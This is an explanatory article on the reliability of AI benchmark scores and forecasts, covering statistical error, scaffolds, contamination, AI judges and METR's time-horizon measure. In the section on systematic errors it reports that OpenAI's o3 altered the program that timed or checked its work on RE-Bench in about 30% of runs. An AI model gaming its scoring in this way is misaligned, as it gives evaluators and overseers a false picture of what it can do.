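# How reliable are measurements and forecasts of AI progress?

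## What it takes to measure AI progress

Measuring AI progress means quantifying how much more AI models can do than earlier ones could. Analysts use test scores, estimates of computing power, surveys, workplace trials and expert judgement, and many extrapolate from these to make forecasts with specific dates. Businesses use the results to choose between models, and governments use them to judge how soon they need rules.

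### Models, benchmarks and the frontier

An AI model is software that has learned patterns from large amounts of data, whereas older programs followed rules that people wrote by hand. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, distinguishes models from systems. GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts. This matters for measurement because nobody tests a model on its own. Testers have to write instructions, known as the prompt, and longer tasks also need a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and runs it through multiple steps.

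A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, and models lose that status quickly. GPT-5 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in August 2025, but by March 2026 the company had reached GPT-5.4.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, for testing AI models. One frequently cited benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming. It consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects, according to the *SWE-bench Verified* page of Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. Each problem began as a real request to fix something. The model receives the project's code and the text of the request, explores the code, and changes it. The testers then run a set of small programs that check whether the changed code behaves as it should. If it does, the problem counts as solved. The model's score is the percentage of problems it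 solves.

AI progress has no unit. The claim that this year's models program much better than last year's may well be true, but it doesn't show how much better they are or whether improvement is speeding up. To get a number, an analyst has to choose an ability, pick tasks to represent it, define success, and count the successes. Each step leaves something out. SWE-bench Verified, for example, measures programming by whether repairs to twelve Python projects pass certain checks. It doesn't cover other languages, the design of new software, or whether a colleague would find the code acceptable. Equal increases in score also may not represent equal gains in ability, so a rise from 40% to 50% isn't necessarily the same improvement as a rise from 85% to 95%.

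### What goes into a score

A score describes an occasion on which someone tested a model, so it depends on the conditions of that occasion as well as on the model. In words:

score = h(capability; benchmark version, prompting or scaffold, computing budget, judge) + error

In symbols, adapted from Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, an audit of the public data behind AI forecasts:

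$$Y = h_{b,v}(\theta;\; p, r, j) + \varepsilon$$

Here $Y$ is the score the tester sees, and $\theta$ (theta) is the model's capability, which nobody observes directly and which may be several abilities rather than one. The benchmark is $b$, its version is $v$, and the prompt or scaffold is $p$. The computing budget, $r$, is how much computation the tester lets the model spend on its answers. The judge, $j$, is the person, program or second model that decides whether an answer is right. The error, $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), covers everything else. Nobody knows the exact form of $h$, so the equation serves only to list what affects the score. Anyone who wants to read a rise in $Y$ as a rise in $\theta$ has to show that the other terms did not change, or correct for any changes.

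A pupil's exam score can change even when her ability doesn't. Suppose she scores 60 out of 100 on a maths paper with forty minutes and no calculator. The next day, having learned nothing more, she scores 78 on an equally hard paper with three hours and a calculator. In an AI evaluation, the calculator corresponds to the scaffold and the extra time to the computing budget. A more lenient examiner would correspond to a change of judge, and an easier paper to a change of version.

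The same thing happens to AI models, and the effects are about as large. Epoch AI, in an essay on why benchmarking is hard, reports that switching the scaffold alone changed GPT-5's result on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11%, and the result of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15%. The best evidence on computing budgets comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six models with far larger token budgets than usual. Tokens are the word-sized pieces of text in which models read and write. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from the usual 1 million tokens per attempt to 10 million increased the average score by 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many subjects, going from 64,000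 tokens to 5 million added 11.9 points. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, an even larger proportional increase added 0.3 points.

Those gains are rough estimates. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and in half of all the runs the testers told the model whether each answer was correct, which few real users could do. Without this feedback, the gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 8.3 points. Even so, the contrast with HealthBench is too large to attribute to noise, so no single correction for computing budget will work on every benchmark. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) found that rankings also depend on the token budget, with the best-performing model changing on all three benchmarks it covered.

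The equation also omits some of the conditions that affect a score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment in which the company ran one of its Claude models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, varying only the machine's computing resources. Under the strictest limits, a task was stopped as soon as it exceeded its allowance. With no limits, the score was 6 points higher, partly because fewer tasks crashed and partly because the model could use heavier methods, such as installing large software libraries, that could never have finished on the smaller machine. Both set-ups are reasonable tests, but they measure slightly different things.

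### Random error and systematic error

The error term combines two kinds of error that need different treatment. One is random error, which scatters repeated measurements around a middle value. Epoch AI ran one model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, under various prompts and settings, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Runs with identical settings varied just as much, so the range is not evidence that the prompts or settings affected the scores.

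Some scatter of this size is what the arithmetic predicts. If a model answers a share $s$ of $n$ questions correctly, and the questions behave like independent draws from a larger pool, the typical random error of the score is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

With $s = 0.77$ and $n = 198$, this comes to 0.03, or 3 percentage points. Analysts usually report a 95% confidence interval, which extends about twice that distance on either side of the score, here roughly 71% to 83%. If the sampling were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. This is not quite the same as a 95% probability that this particular interval contains it, though people often read it that way. Random error shrinks slowly as data is added, so a tester needs four times as many questions to halve the width of the interval.

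Systematic error shifts every measurement in the same direction and does not shrink with more data. For example, an OpenAI review of coding benchmarks describes a task in which the example text in the instructions begins with one space, but the hidden test requires two. A model that follows the instructions will fail every time. Epoch AI has estimated that 5 to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified have faults. If all of those faults caused correct solutions to fail, a perfect programmer would score between 90% and 95%.

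Other systematic errors raise scores. The most familiar is contamination, which occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers get into a model's training data, so that the model can recall what it should have worked out. In February 2026, OpenAI gave contamination as its reason for abandoning SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had published eighteen months earlier and that had become a standard measure of progress (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Faulty checks lower scores, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out the effect of contamination.

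A measurement is precise if repeats agree closely, and accurate if they lie close to the true value. A tester who ran a contaminated benchmark a thousand times would get a narrow interval around the wrong value. The usual confidence interval, which analysts compute from the number of questions, covers only random error. On the coding tests that Anthropic examined, these intervals already span 1 to 2 percentage points, and differences due to hardware add to that uncertainty.

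False precision means stating a number more exactly than the evidence allows. A model that answers 153 of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions correctly scores 77.27%. But a single question changes the score by half a point, and the confidence interval is twelve points wide, so the decimals carry no information about the model. "About 77%, give or take 6 points" better reflects the evidence, though this range accounts only for chance in which questions were selected.

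### Levels and rates

Measuring the level of AI capability, such as how capable a model is today, is different from measuring the rate at which models are improving. An error that ruins one measurement may barely affect the other.

If every measurement of an AI capability is too high by the same factor, the measured growth rate is still correct, because the factor cancels when an analyst divides one measurement by another. But a forecast of when the capability will reach some threshold will be wrong. For example, if the capability doubles every six months and every measurement is ten times too high, the forecast will be off by about 20 months, because a tenfold rise takes 3.3 doublings.

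Now suppose instead that the measurements are accurate at first but their error grows. True capability doubles every year, and better scaffolds add another doubling to the measured value, which therefore doubles every six months. Someone who uses that rate to forecast the progress of the models alone will expect a thousandfold gain in five years, when it will take ten. Errors in a growth rate compound, so uncertainty about the rate leads to very wide ranges for the future. For example, Bengio and colleagues report projections that training methods will use computing power two to six times more efficiently each year, which compounds to between 16 and nearly 1,300 times after four years.

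Errors that grow or jump are common in AI testing. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environment and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and the models it retested scored significantly higher. Combining old and new scores in one chart would have made the effect of the new setup look like progress in the models, so Epoch AI's standard chart now leaves out the old results. A fixed computing budget can instead make progress look slower than it is. McFadyen and colleagues found that on FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped gaining from extra tokens fairly early, while later models generally kept improving. A small budget, even if it is the same for every model, therefore understates the abilities of newer models more.

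Random error also affects measurements of change more than measurements of a single model's performance. If two models score 74% and 80% on separate sets of 198 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 6 points, but the difference between them has a margin of about 8, so the apparent gain might be due to chance. The comparison is somewhat more precise when both models answer the same questions, because a question that is unusually hard for one is often hard for the other. METR (2026), which measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, notes that shared errors make its comparisons between models slightly more precise than its estimates for any single model.

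### Four obstacles

Data on AI progress can be missing or can measure the wrong thing. When METR revised its test in January 2026, it had timed human experts on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the others (METR, 2026). METR (2026) also paid four maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project's code, to review repairs from SWE-bench Verified, and found that many repairs that pass the benchmark's checks would not be accepted into the project. More test runs would not help with either problem. METR would need to time more experts on the long tasks, and measuring whether repairs are acceptable would take a different test.

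Data may also arrive late. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covered events only up to 15 July, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that such a gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. Companies also withhold data. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the record of how well Anthropic's successive models predict text, and wrote that AI companies rarely share such figures. Withheld data pose a problem that other missing data may not, because the company has seen the figures and chooses which to release. Outsiders therefore have no grounds for treating the released figures as typical.

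### When an error matters

Every measurement of AI has at least one of these faults, so rejecting all flawed measurements would leave none. A more useful standard is to trust a number for a given question if its likely errors are too small to change the answer.

Whether a measurement is accurate enough depends on the question it is used to answer. GPQA-Diamond offers four choices per question, so blind guessing would earn about 25%. A model that scores 77% with a margin of error of 6 points is clearly doing better than guessing, but the margin is too wide to show that it beats a rival with 74%. The margin also doesn't help establish whether the model can reason about science or only recall answers it has seen, because it doesn't account for contamination. Anthropic applies much the same reasoning to public rankings of coding models when it advises scepticism about any lead below 3 percentage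 points until the testers have documented and matched their set-ups. The required accuracy of a forecast date also depends on its use. An error of 20 months hardly affects someone who asks whether a capability will arrive before 2050, but it makes the forecast useless to someone planning next year's budget.

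## From test answers to a score

To score a model on a benchmark, the tester sends it each question with fixed instructions, extracts the final answer from its response, and passes that answer to the judge. On most tests, the judge marks each answer 1 or 0, and the score is the average of these marks.

Chance affects the score in two ways. The test includes only a sample of the possible questions, and most models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Statistical methods handle both well, but they help much less with a wrong answer key or a lenient judge.

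### The standard error of a score

Let $p$ be the probability that a model answers a randomly chosen question correctly. Its mark on that question is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 with probability $1-p$, so the average mark is $p$. The variance is the average squared distance from that average:

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

When questions are independent, their variances add, so the total of $n$ marks has variance $np(1-p)$. The score is that total divided by $n$, so its variance is $np(1-p)/n^2 = p(1-p)/n$. The standard error is the square root of this variance. Testers don't know $p$, so they use the observed score instead.

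A score of 62% on 200 questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.62 \times 0.38 / 200}$, or 3.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 6.7 points, either way, so it runs from about 55% to 69%.

The formula is very old, but AI companies were slow to use it. Miller (2024), who works at Anthropic, complained in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that the industry printed the highest score in bold without checking whether the lead could be due to chance. Miller proposed treating the questions on a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. The aim is to estimate how the model would do on the whole pool, which is closer to measuring a skill than a score on 200 particular questions is. The pool is a simplifying assumption, since test authors write and select questions rather than drawing them at random. If their selection is biased, the interval will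 be biased too, and the formula provides no way to detect this.

Averaging repeated attempts at each question also reduces the variance of a model's score. Under Miller's framework, if questions range evenly from impossible to trivial for the model, making two attempts at each instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and making four cuts it by half. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

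### Questions that come in groups

The derivation assumed that questions are independent, but in many tests they aren't. A reading test may have five questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage will probably miss several of them.

Suppose the 200 questions form 40 groups of five, and the marks within a group have a correlation of 0.5. Write $v$ for the variance of one mark. The total for a group contains five variances of $v$ each, plus 20 covariances (one for each ordered pair of different questions) of $0.5v$ each. That makes $15v$, where independent questions would give $5v$. For groups of $m$ questions with correlation $\rho$, the variance grows by the factor

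$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

which is 3 here. The standard error grows by $\sqrt{3}$, from 3.4 points to 5.9, and the interval now reaches nearly 12 points either way. The 200 questions carry about as much information as 67 independent ones.

Effects of this size occur in real tests. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which poses each school mathematics problem in several languages, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. An analyst therefore has to measure the correlation between answers to related questions, because its strength can't be inferred from the test's layout.

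Repeated answers to one question also form a group. *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (March 2025) criticized the reports companies publish with new models for still generally lacking intervals. It quotes a reply from Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who said the company does calculate them internally and blamed their absence on convention, laziness and the wish to write for a wide audience. To illustrate the difficulty, he asked what the sample size is when a test has 150 questions across three topics and ten answers to each question. For a claim about science questions in general, it is at most 150, not 1,500, and it is lower if scores on questions about the same topic rise and fall together.

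### Comparing two models

Most readers want to know which of two models is better. If the models answered different questions, the variances of their scores add. If they answered the same ones, the tester can subtract one model's mark from the other's on each question and analyse the differences. The variance of the difference is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

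and the last term is a gain whenever the two models tend to find the same questions hard.

Suppose two models score 62% and 68% on the same 200 questions. From the scores alone, an analyst would estimate a lead of 6 points, give or take 9.3, which could easily be chance. Now suppose the results for each question show that both models did the same on 168 questions, the stronger model alone solved 22, and the weaker model alone solved 10. The lead is still 6 points, but the margin of error falls to 5.5, so the interval just excludes zero. This improvement requires only publishing the results for each question, which many companies do not do.

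A tester can also calculate how many questions a comparison needs. In Miller's example, a test needs about 969 independent questions to detect a true difference of 3 points 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. That assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the models and no randomness in their answers. With 198 questions, the length of GPQA-Diamond, and one random answer to each, the smallest difference a tester can reliably detect is 13.2 points. Ten answers to each question reduce it to 7.5 points, which is still larger than many published leads between rival models.

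### When the test is small

The factor of 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, the bell curve that averages approach as data accumulate. On a short test, this approximation may be poor. If a model gets 19 of 20 questions right, the usual formula gives an interval from 85% to 105%. If it gets all 20 right, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has zero width, even though 20 questions can't establish that the model never makes mistakes.

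In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) criticise Miller's approach mainly on this point. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the bell curve. They simulated tests on which they knew the model's true score, and counted how often the interval contained it. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true score 92.5% of the time. Intervals using Miller's correction for grouped questions also contained it too rarely on small tests. They recommend the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927 that stays between 0% and 100%, or a Bayesian interval, which starts from a stated assumption about the plausible scores and updates it with the marks. For 20 right answers out of 20, both put the lower limit at about 84%.

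Bowyer and colleagues call the failure "fairly catastrophic", which seems strong for a shortfall of 2.5 percentage points at 100 questions. They agree that the usual formula works on tests with thousands of questions. But expensive expert-written tests often have only tens of questions, and the better intervals take one line of code, so there is little reason to keep the worse method. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) makes a similar case about repeated attempts. In its trials on mathematics competitions, Bayesian averages produced a stable ranking of models with fewer attempts than pass@k, the common measure that counts a question as solved if any of $k$ attempts succeeds.

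*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, models all the layers of a test together: attempts within questions, questions within subjects, and subjects within an overall ability. Estimates for each layer use information from the others. For example, if a subject has only a dozen results, the framework pulls its estimate towards the average of the other subjects, and the pull weakens as results accumulate. This method, called partial pooling, lets the institute work with fewer than 20 results per evaluation, which is common when one task can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

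One of their examples uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, which solved about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Averaging all the answers gives about 78%, which is close to the reasoning score mostly because the reasoning tests were longer. The hierarchical estimate is midway between the two subject scores and has a much wider interval, which is appropriate when generalising from only two subjects. A plain average of the two subject scores would also stop the longer tests from dominating, but it would not account for the uncertainty of having only two subjects.

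The framework declares two models equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is a weakness because, when data are scarce, an interval can be wide enough to contain almost any other, so two models can be declared equivalent when there is too little data to tell. The evidence for the general approach is better. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared four methods and found that hierarchical estimates of the effect of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from the main alternative, which resamples whole groups of questions. NIST, the US standards agency, found in its report AI 800-3 that related statistical models give much the same scores as simpler methods and estimate the uncertainty more efficiently, but require more assumptions.

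### Errors that more questions do not cure

None of these methods corrects systematic error, which has at least six sources in AI testing.

**Wrong answer keys.** Epoch AI estimates that 5 to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified have faults. These faults matter most for the best models. If 8% of the problems reject every correct solution, a model that scores 90% can gain only two more points by programming better. A score above 92% would be a warning, because the model would have to give wrong answers that match the key, perhaps from memory.

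**Leaked questions.** Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, tested directly whether models had memorized the benchmark. They gave models only the text of a bug report, without access to the project, and asked which file contained the fault. The best model was right 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, but no model exceeded 53% on projects outside the benchmark. Some of that gap may exist because the benchmark's twelve projects are famous, so models would know their layout even if they hadn't seen the questions. The gap also measures recall, so nobody can convert it directly into points of inflated score.

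**The scaffold.** Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed about 30,000 runs on nine benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. They asked how well a ranking of models under one scaffold matches the ranking under another, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The answer ranged from 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results, to 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites. Their formula for the reliability of a ranking explains why longer tests are little help:

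$$R = \frac{V_M}{V_M + \dfrac{V_{MS}}{k} + \dfrac{V_{MT}}{n} + \dfrac{V_E}{nk}}$$

$V_M$ is the variance due to lasting differences between models, $V_{MS}$ is the variance that arises because some models suit some scaffolds, $V_{MT}$ is the variance that arises because some models suit some tasks, and $V_E$ is the remaining noise. The test uses $n$ tasks and $k$ scaffolds. As $n$ grows, the contributions of $V_{MT}$ and $V_E$ vanish, but $V_{MS}/k$ does not change. On Online-Mind2Web, adding infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability from 0.148 to 0.153, and the gain would not exceed about 0.10 on any benchmark.

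Those figures are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for the Online-Mind2Web agreement runs from almost 0 to 0.58. But in the same data, rankings of complete systems, meaning a model together with its scaffold, have a reliability above 0.93. A company choosing a product can therefore rely on such a ranking far more than an analyst comparing the underlying models can.

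A larger token budget, without feedback, added 8.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam. That is more than the 6.7-point margin of error in the 200-question example, and no confidence interval accounts for this effect.

**AI judges.** Many tests have answers that can't be marked with an answer key, so testers use another AI model to mark them. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) used AI judges to compare two statistical methods for finding related terms in research papers. One judge, Google's Gemini, accepted 86% of the pairs of terms it was given. When a judge accepts most pairs, a better method has little room to score higher, and collecting more verdicts from that judge doesn't help. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against calculating uncertainty intervals from raw AI verdicts, because these intervals describe how consistently the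 judge marks, not how correctly. One remedy is to have people mark a sample of the same answers and use their disagreements with the judge to correct the rest of its verdicts.

**Gaming the scoring.** A model can also score points without doing the task, for example by altering the program that times or checks its work. METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 did this in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On another of METR's task sets, the rate was 0.7%. The rate depends heavily on the test as well as the model. Testers have to read the records of the runs to find it, because the score counts successful cheating as success.

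### Right once and right every time

An average also hides how a model's failures are spread. Two models can both answer 97% of questions correctly even if one always fails on the same few and the other fails occasionally on any of them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built to measure this on tasks people find easy.

Google published the benchmark in November 2026. It has 544 questions in 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 316 of the questions include an image and that Google keeps 432 of the 544 private to limit leakage.

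Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. With credit for any success in four tries, those five passed every question family. When they had to get all four variants in a family right on all four tries, they averaged 86%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points, as the weaker models could nearly always reach the right answer but often failed to give it.

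The 86% cannot be calculated from the single-try score alone. Four tries at four variants make 16 answers per family. If each answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, a model would answer all 16 correctly in only 61% of the families ($0.97^{16}$). With the same number of errors, the figure would be 52% if no family had more than one error, and 97% if the errors filled whole families. The real figure is well above 61%, so the best models' errors are concentrated in a minority of families, and the models are dependable on the rest. Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, most commonly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

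Bunching also weakens a popular argument about AI agents. Rojas notes that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most multi-step tasks if small errors compound. For example, a model with a 3% chance of error at each step would fail more than half of 23-step tasks if its errors were independent and it couldn't correct them. If its errors are bunched, it may complete a long task that avoids its weak spots but repeatedly fail one that doesn't. A buyer would learn more from testing the model on the particular steps of the job than from estimating its success rate from its average accuracy.

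The 86% doesn't estimate how reliable these models are on everyday questions in general. An original question entered the benchmark only if at least one of five models from early to mid-2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries, and a human reviewer found the failure absurd. Excluding questions that all five models always answered correctly pushes the result down. With 136 families, the random error on one model's result is about 6 points either way, so small differences in the ranking mean little.

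Even so, the benchmark shows that models with almost perfect average scores still fail repeatedly at some tasks that most people can do. How much this matters depends on whether someone checks the answers. A person who reads each answer and can ask again gets results close to the 100% figure. A company that lets a model process invoices overnight needs it to be right every time, so a score of 97% on a single try overstates how well the model will meet that need.

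## Time horizons and their error bars

A percentage score means little outside its own benchmark, so METR reports its results in a unit that people already understand, human working time. A model's time horizon is the time a human expert needs to complete tasks at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure. It put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, at around 50 minutes, and found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

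The *New York Times* compared METR's chart of these horizons to Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth in the power of computer chips. But *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that each point on the chart is a statistical estimate, not a direct physical measurement. Each estimate depends on which tasks METR chose, how long people took to do them, and what curve METR fitted to the results.

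### How METR calculates a horizon

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes the version of the task suite that METR used from January 2026. This version has 228 tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The tasks range from choices that take a person a second to projects that take up to 30 hours. Each comes with instructions and a program that marks the result as a pass or a fail.

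METR measures how long a task takes people by paying professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do it as fast as they can. It discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful ones. If two people take 1 hour and 4 hours, the geometric mean is $\sqrt{1 \times 4} = 2$ hours, compared with an ordinary average of 2.5. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, METR has no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate instead.

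The model then attempts each task, normally six times, inside a scaffold. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that reviewers check the runs for cases where the model gamed the scoring or ran short of tokens. A full evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

Next, METR fits a curve that links the model's chance of success to the length of the task:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

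Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, and $\beta$ (beta) sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance of success is one half, so $h$ is the time horizon. METR chooses the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Because some tasks are closely related, METR groups the tasks into about 80 families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size.

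The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate $p$:

$$H_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $h$ at 12 hours and $\beta$ at 0.6, roughly the values for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is $12 \times (1/4)^{1/0.6}$, or about 1.2 hours. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore shortens the horizon tenfold. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Kwa (2026), in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, estimated that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths. Almost none of the tasks could be broken, because if 2% were, every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

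A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the work a model can do, measured by how long it takes people. People often misread it as how long the model can work alone, but models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The model's even chance of success on two-hour tasks is an average, and its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

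### What the interval covers

METR calculates its 95% intervals with the bootstrap, which imitates drawing a fresh test by resampling the existing one. A program picks task families at random, with repeats allowed, then tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks. It fits the curve to this sample and repeats the process many times. Each fit gives a time horizon, and the interval covers the middle 95% of these horizons.

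Resampling whole families and tasks matters because repeated attempts at the same task add little information. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases. The figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent and METR's curve had given the right chance of success. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, Barry (2026) identifies the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

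The intervals are so wide because, under this formula, success falls gradually with task length, so a modest error in the score becomes a large error in the horizon. Suppose a model's true success rate on 12-hour tasks is 50%, but the tasks in the suite happen to suit it and it scores 60%. With $\beta$ at 0.6, a curve fitted through that score overestimates the horizon by a factor of $(0.6/0.4)^{1/0.6}$, or about 2. Ten points is about the 95% margin of error on a test with 100 independent questions.

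### Running out of hard tasks

A time horizon is easiest to estimate when a model passes many tasks and fails many others. As models came to pass nearly every task in the suite, the upper ends of the error bars rose far above the estimates.

| Model | Task suite | Estimate | 95% interval | Upper limit as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | original | 56 min | 28 min to 1 h 34 min | 1.7 |
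| GPT-5 | original | 2 h 18 min | 1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | original | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026, corrected | about 12 h | 5 h 18 min to 66 h | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | January 2026, corrected | at least 16 h | no reliable upper limit | – |

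Kwa wrote of the first Opus 4.5 figure that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. In January 2026 METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which roughly halved the gap between the estimate and its upper limit. The improvement lasted a few weeks, until METR added Opus 4.6 in February. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take its 12-hour figure literally.

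METR first published a higher figure for Opus 4.6. On 3 March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its fitting program, which had included a penalty on steep curves that slightly flattened every curve. A strong model's successes on short and medium tasks fix one end of its curve, so a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which made the horizon too long. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the earlier figure for Opus 4.6 can't have been much above 15 hours. Both figures are well inside the interval, but the interval couldn't have revealed the mistake because the program applied the same penalty to every resampled test.

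Barry then tried eleven other ways of fitting the data to see whether they would change the answer. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Most gave a shorter 50% horizon than METR's.

One of Barry's experiments shows a defect in the standard curve, which can lower a model's 50% horizon when the model performs better. He altered the Opus 4.6 data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than it actually did. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although its 80% horizon almost doubled. The standard curve gives failure on very easy tasks almost no probability, so a few such failures force the whole curve to be shallow, and a shallow curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve could drop more steeply.

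In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, noting that its task suite could not reliably measure anything above that. The suite could still show that Mythos Preview was very capable, but models with 20-hour and 100-hour horizons would have looked much alike.

### Which tasks are in the suite

The choice of tasks also affects the results in ways that resampling can't detect. METR has published the instructions and solutions for 34 of the 228 tasks and asked companies not to train on them. Barry recalculated the horizons without these tasks. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from removing five long AI research tasks from RE-Bench. On one of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded every time, whereas Opus 4.5 never had.

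Contamination would produce this pattern. METR asked Anthropic, which replied that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, though outsiders can't check this. Barry thinks the successes are legitimate, since Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at other tasks that involve making a program faster or more accurate. Even if he is right, a handful of tasks accounts for nearly five hours of the estimate.

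A more basic complaint is that the tasks are unlike real work, because they are self-contained, have clear goals, and can be scored by a program. METR agrees that this matters, and advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours, since an employee who knew the project would need less. Its studies found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks. Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. In visual computer use, where a model has to read a screen and click on things, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

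METR has argued that the growth trend applies more widely than the specific time horizons, since horizons in other fields have also grown exponentially. Nathan Witkin, a critic of METR's chart, replied in the AI publication Transformer that this evidence is weaker than it looks. Many of the other benchmarks also rely on guessed human times and unrealistic tasks, and AI companies train hard for all of them. If the benchmarks share these faults, their similar trends partly reflect the same errors.

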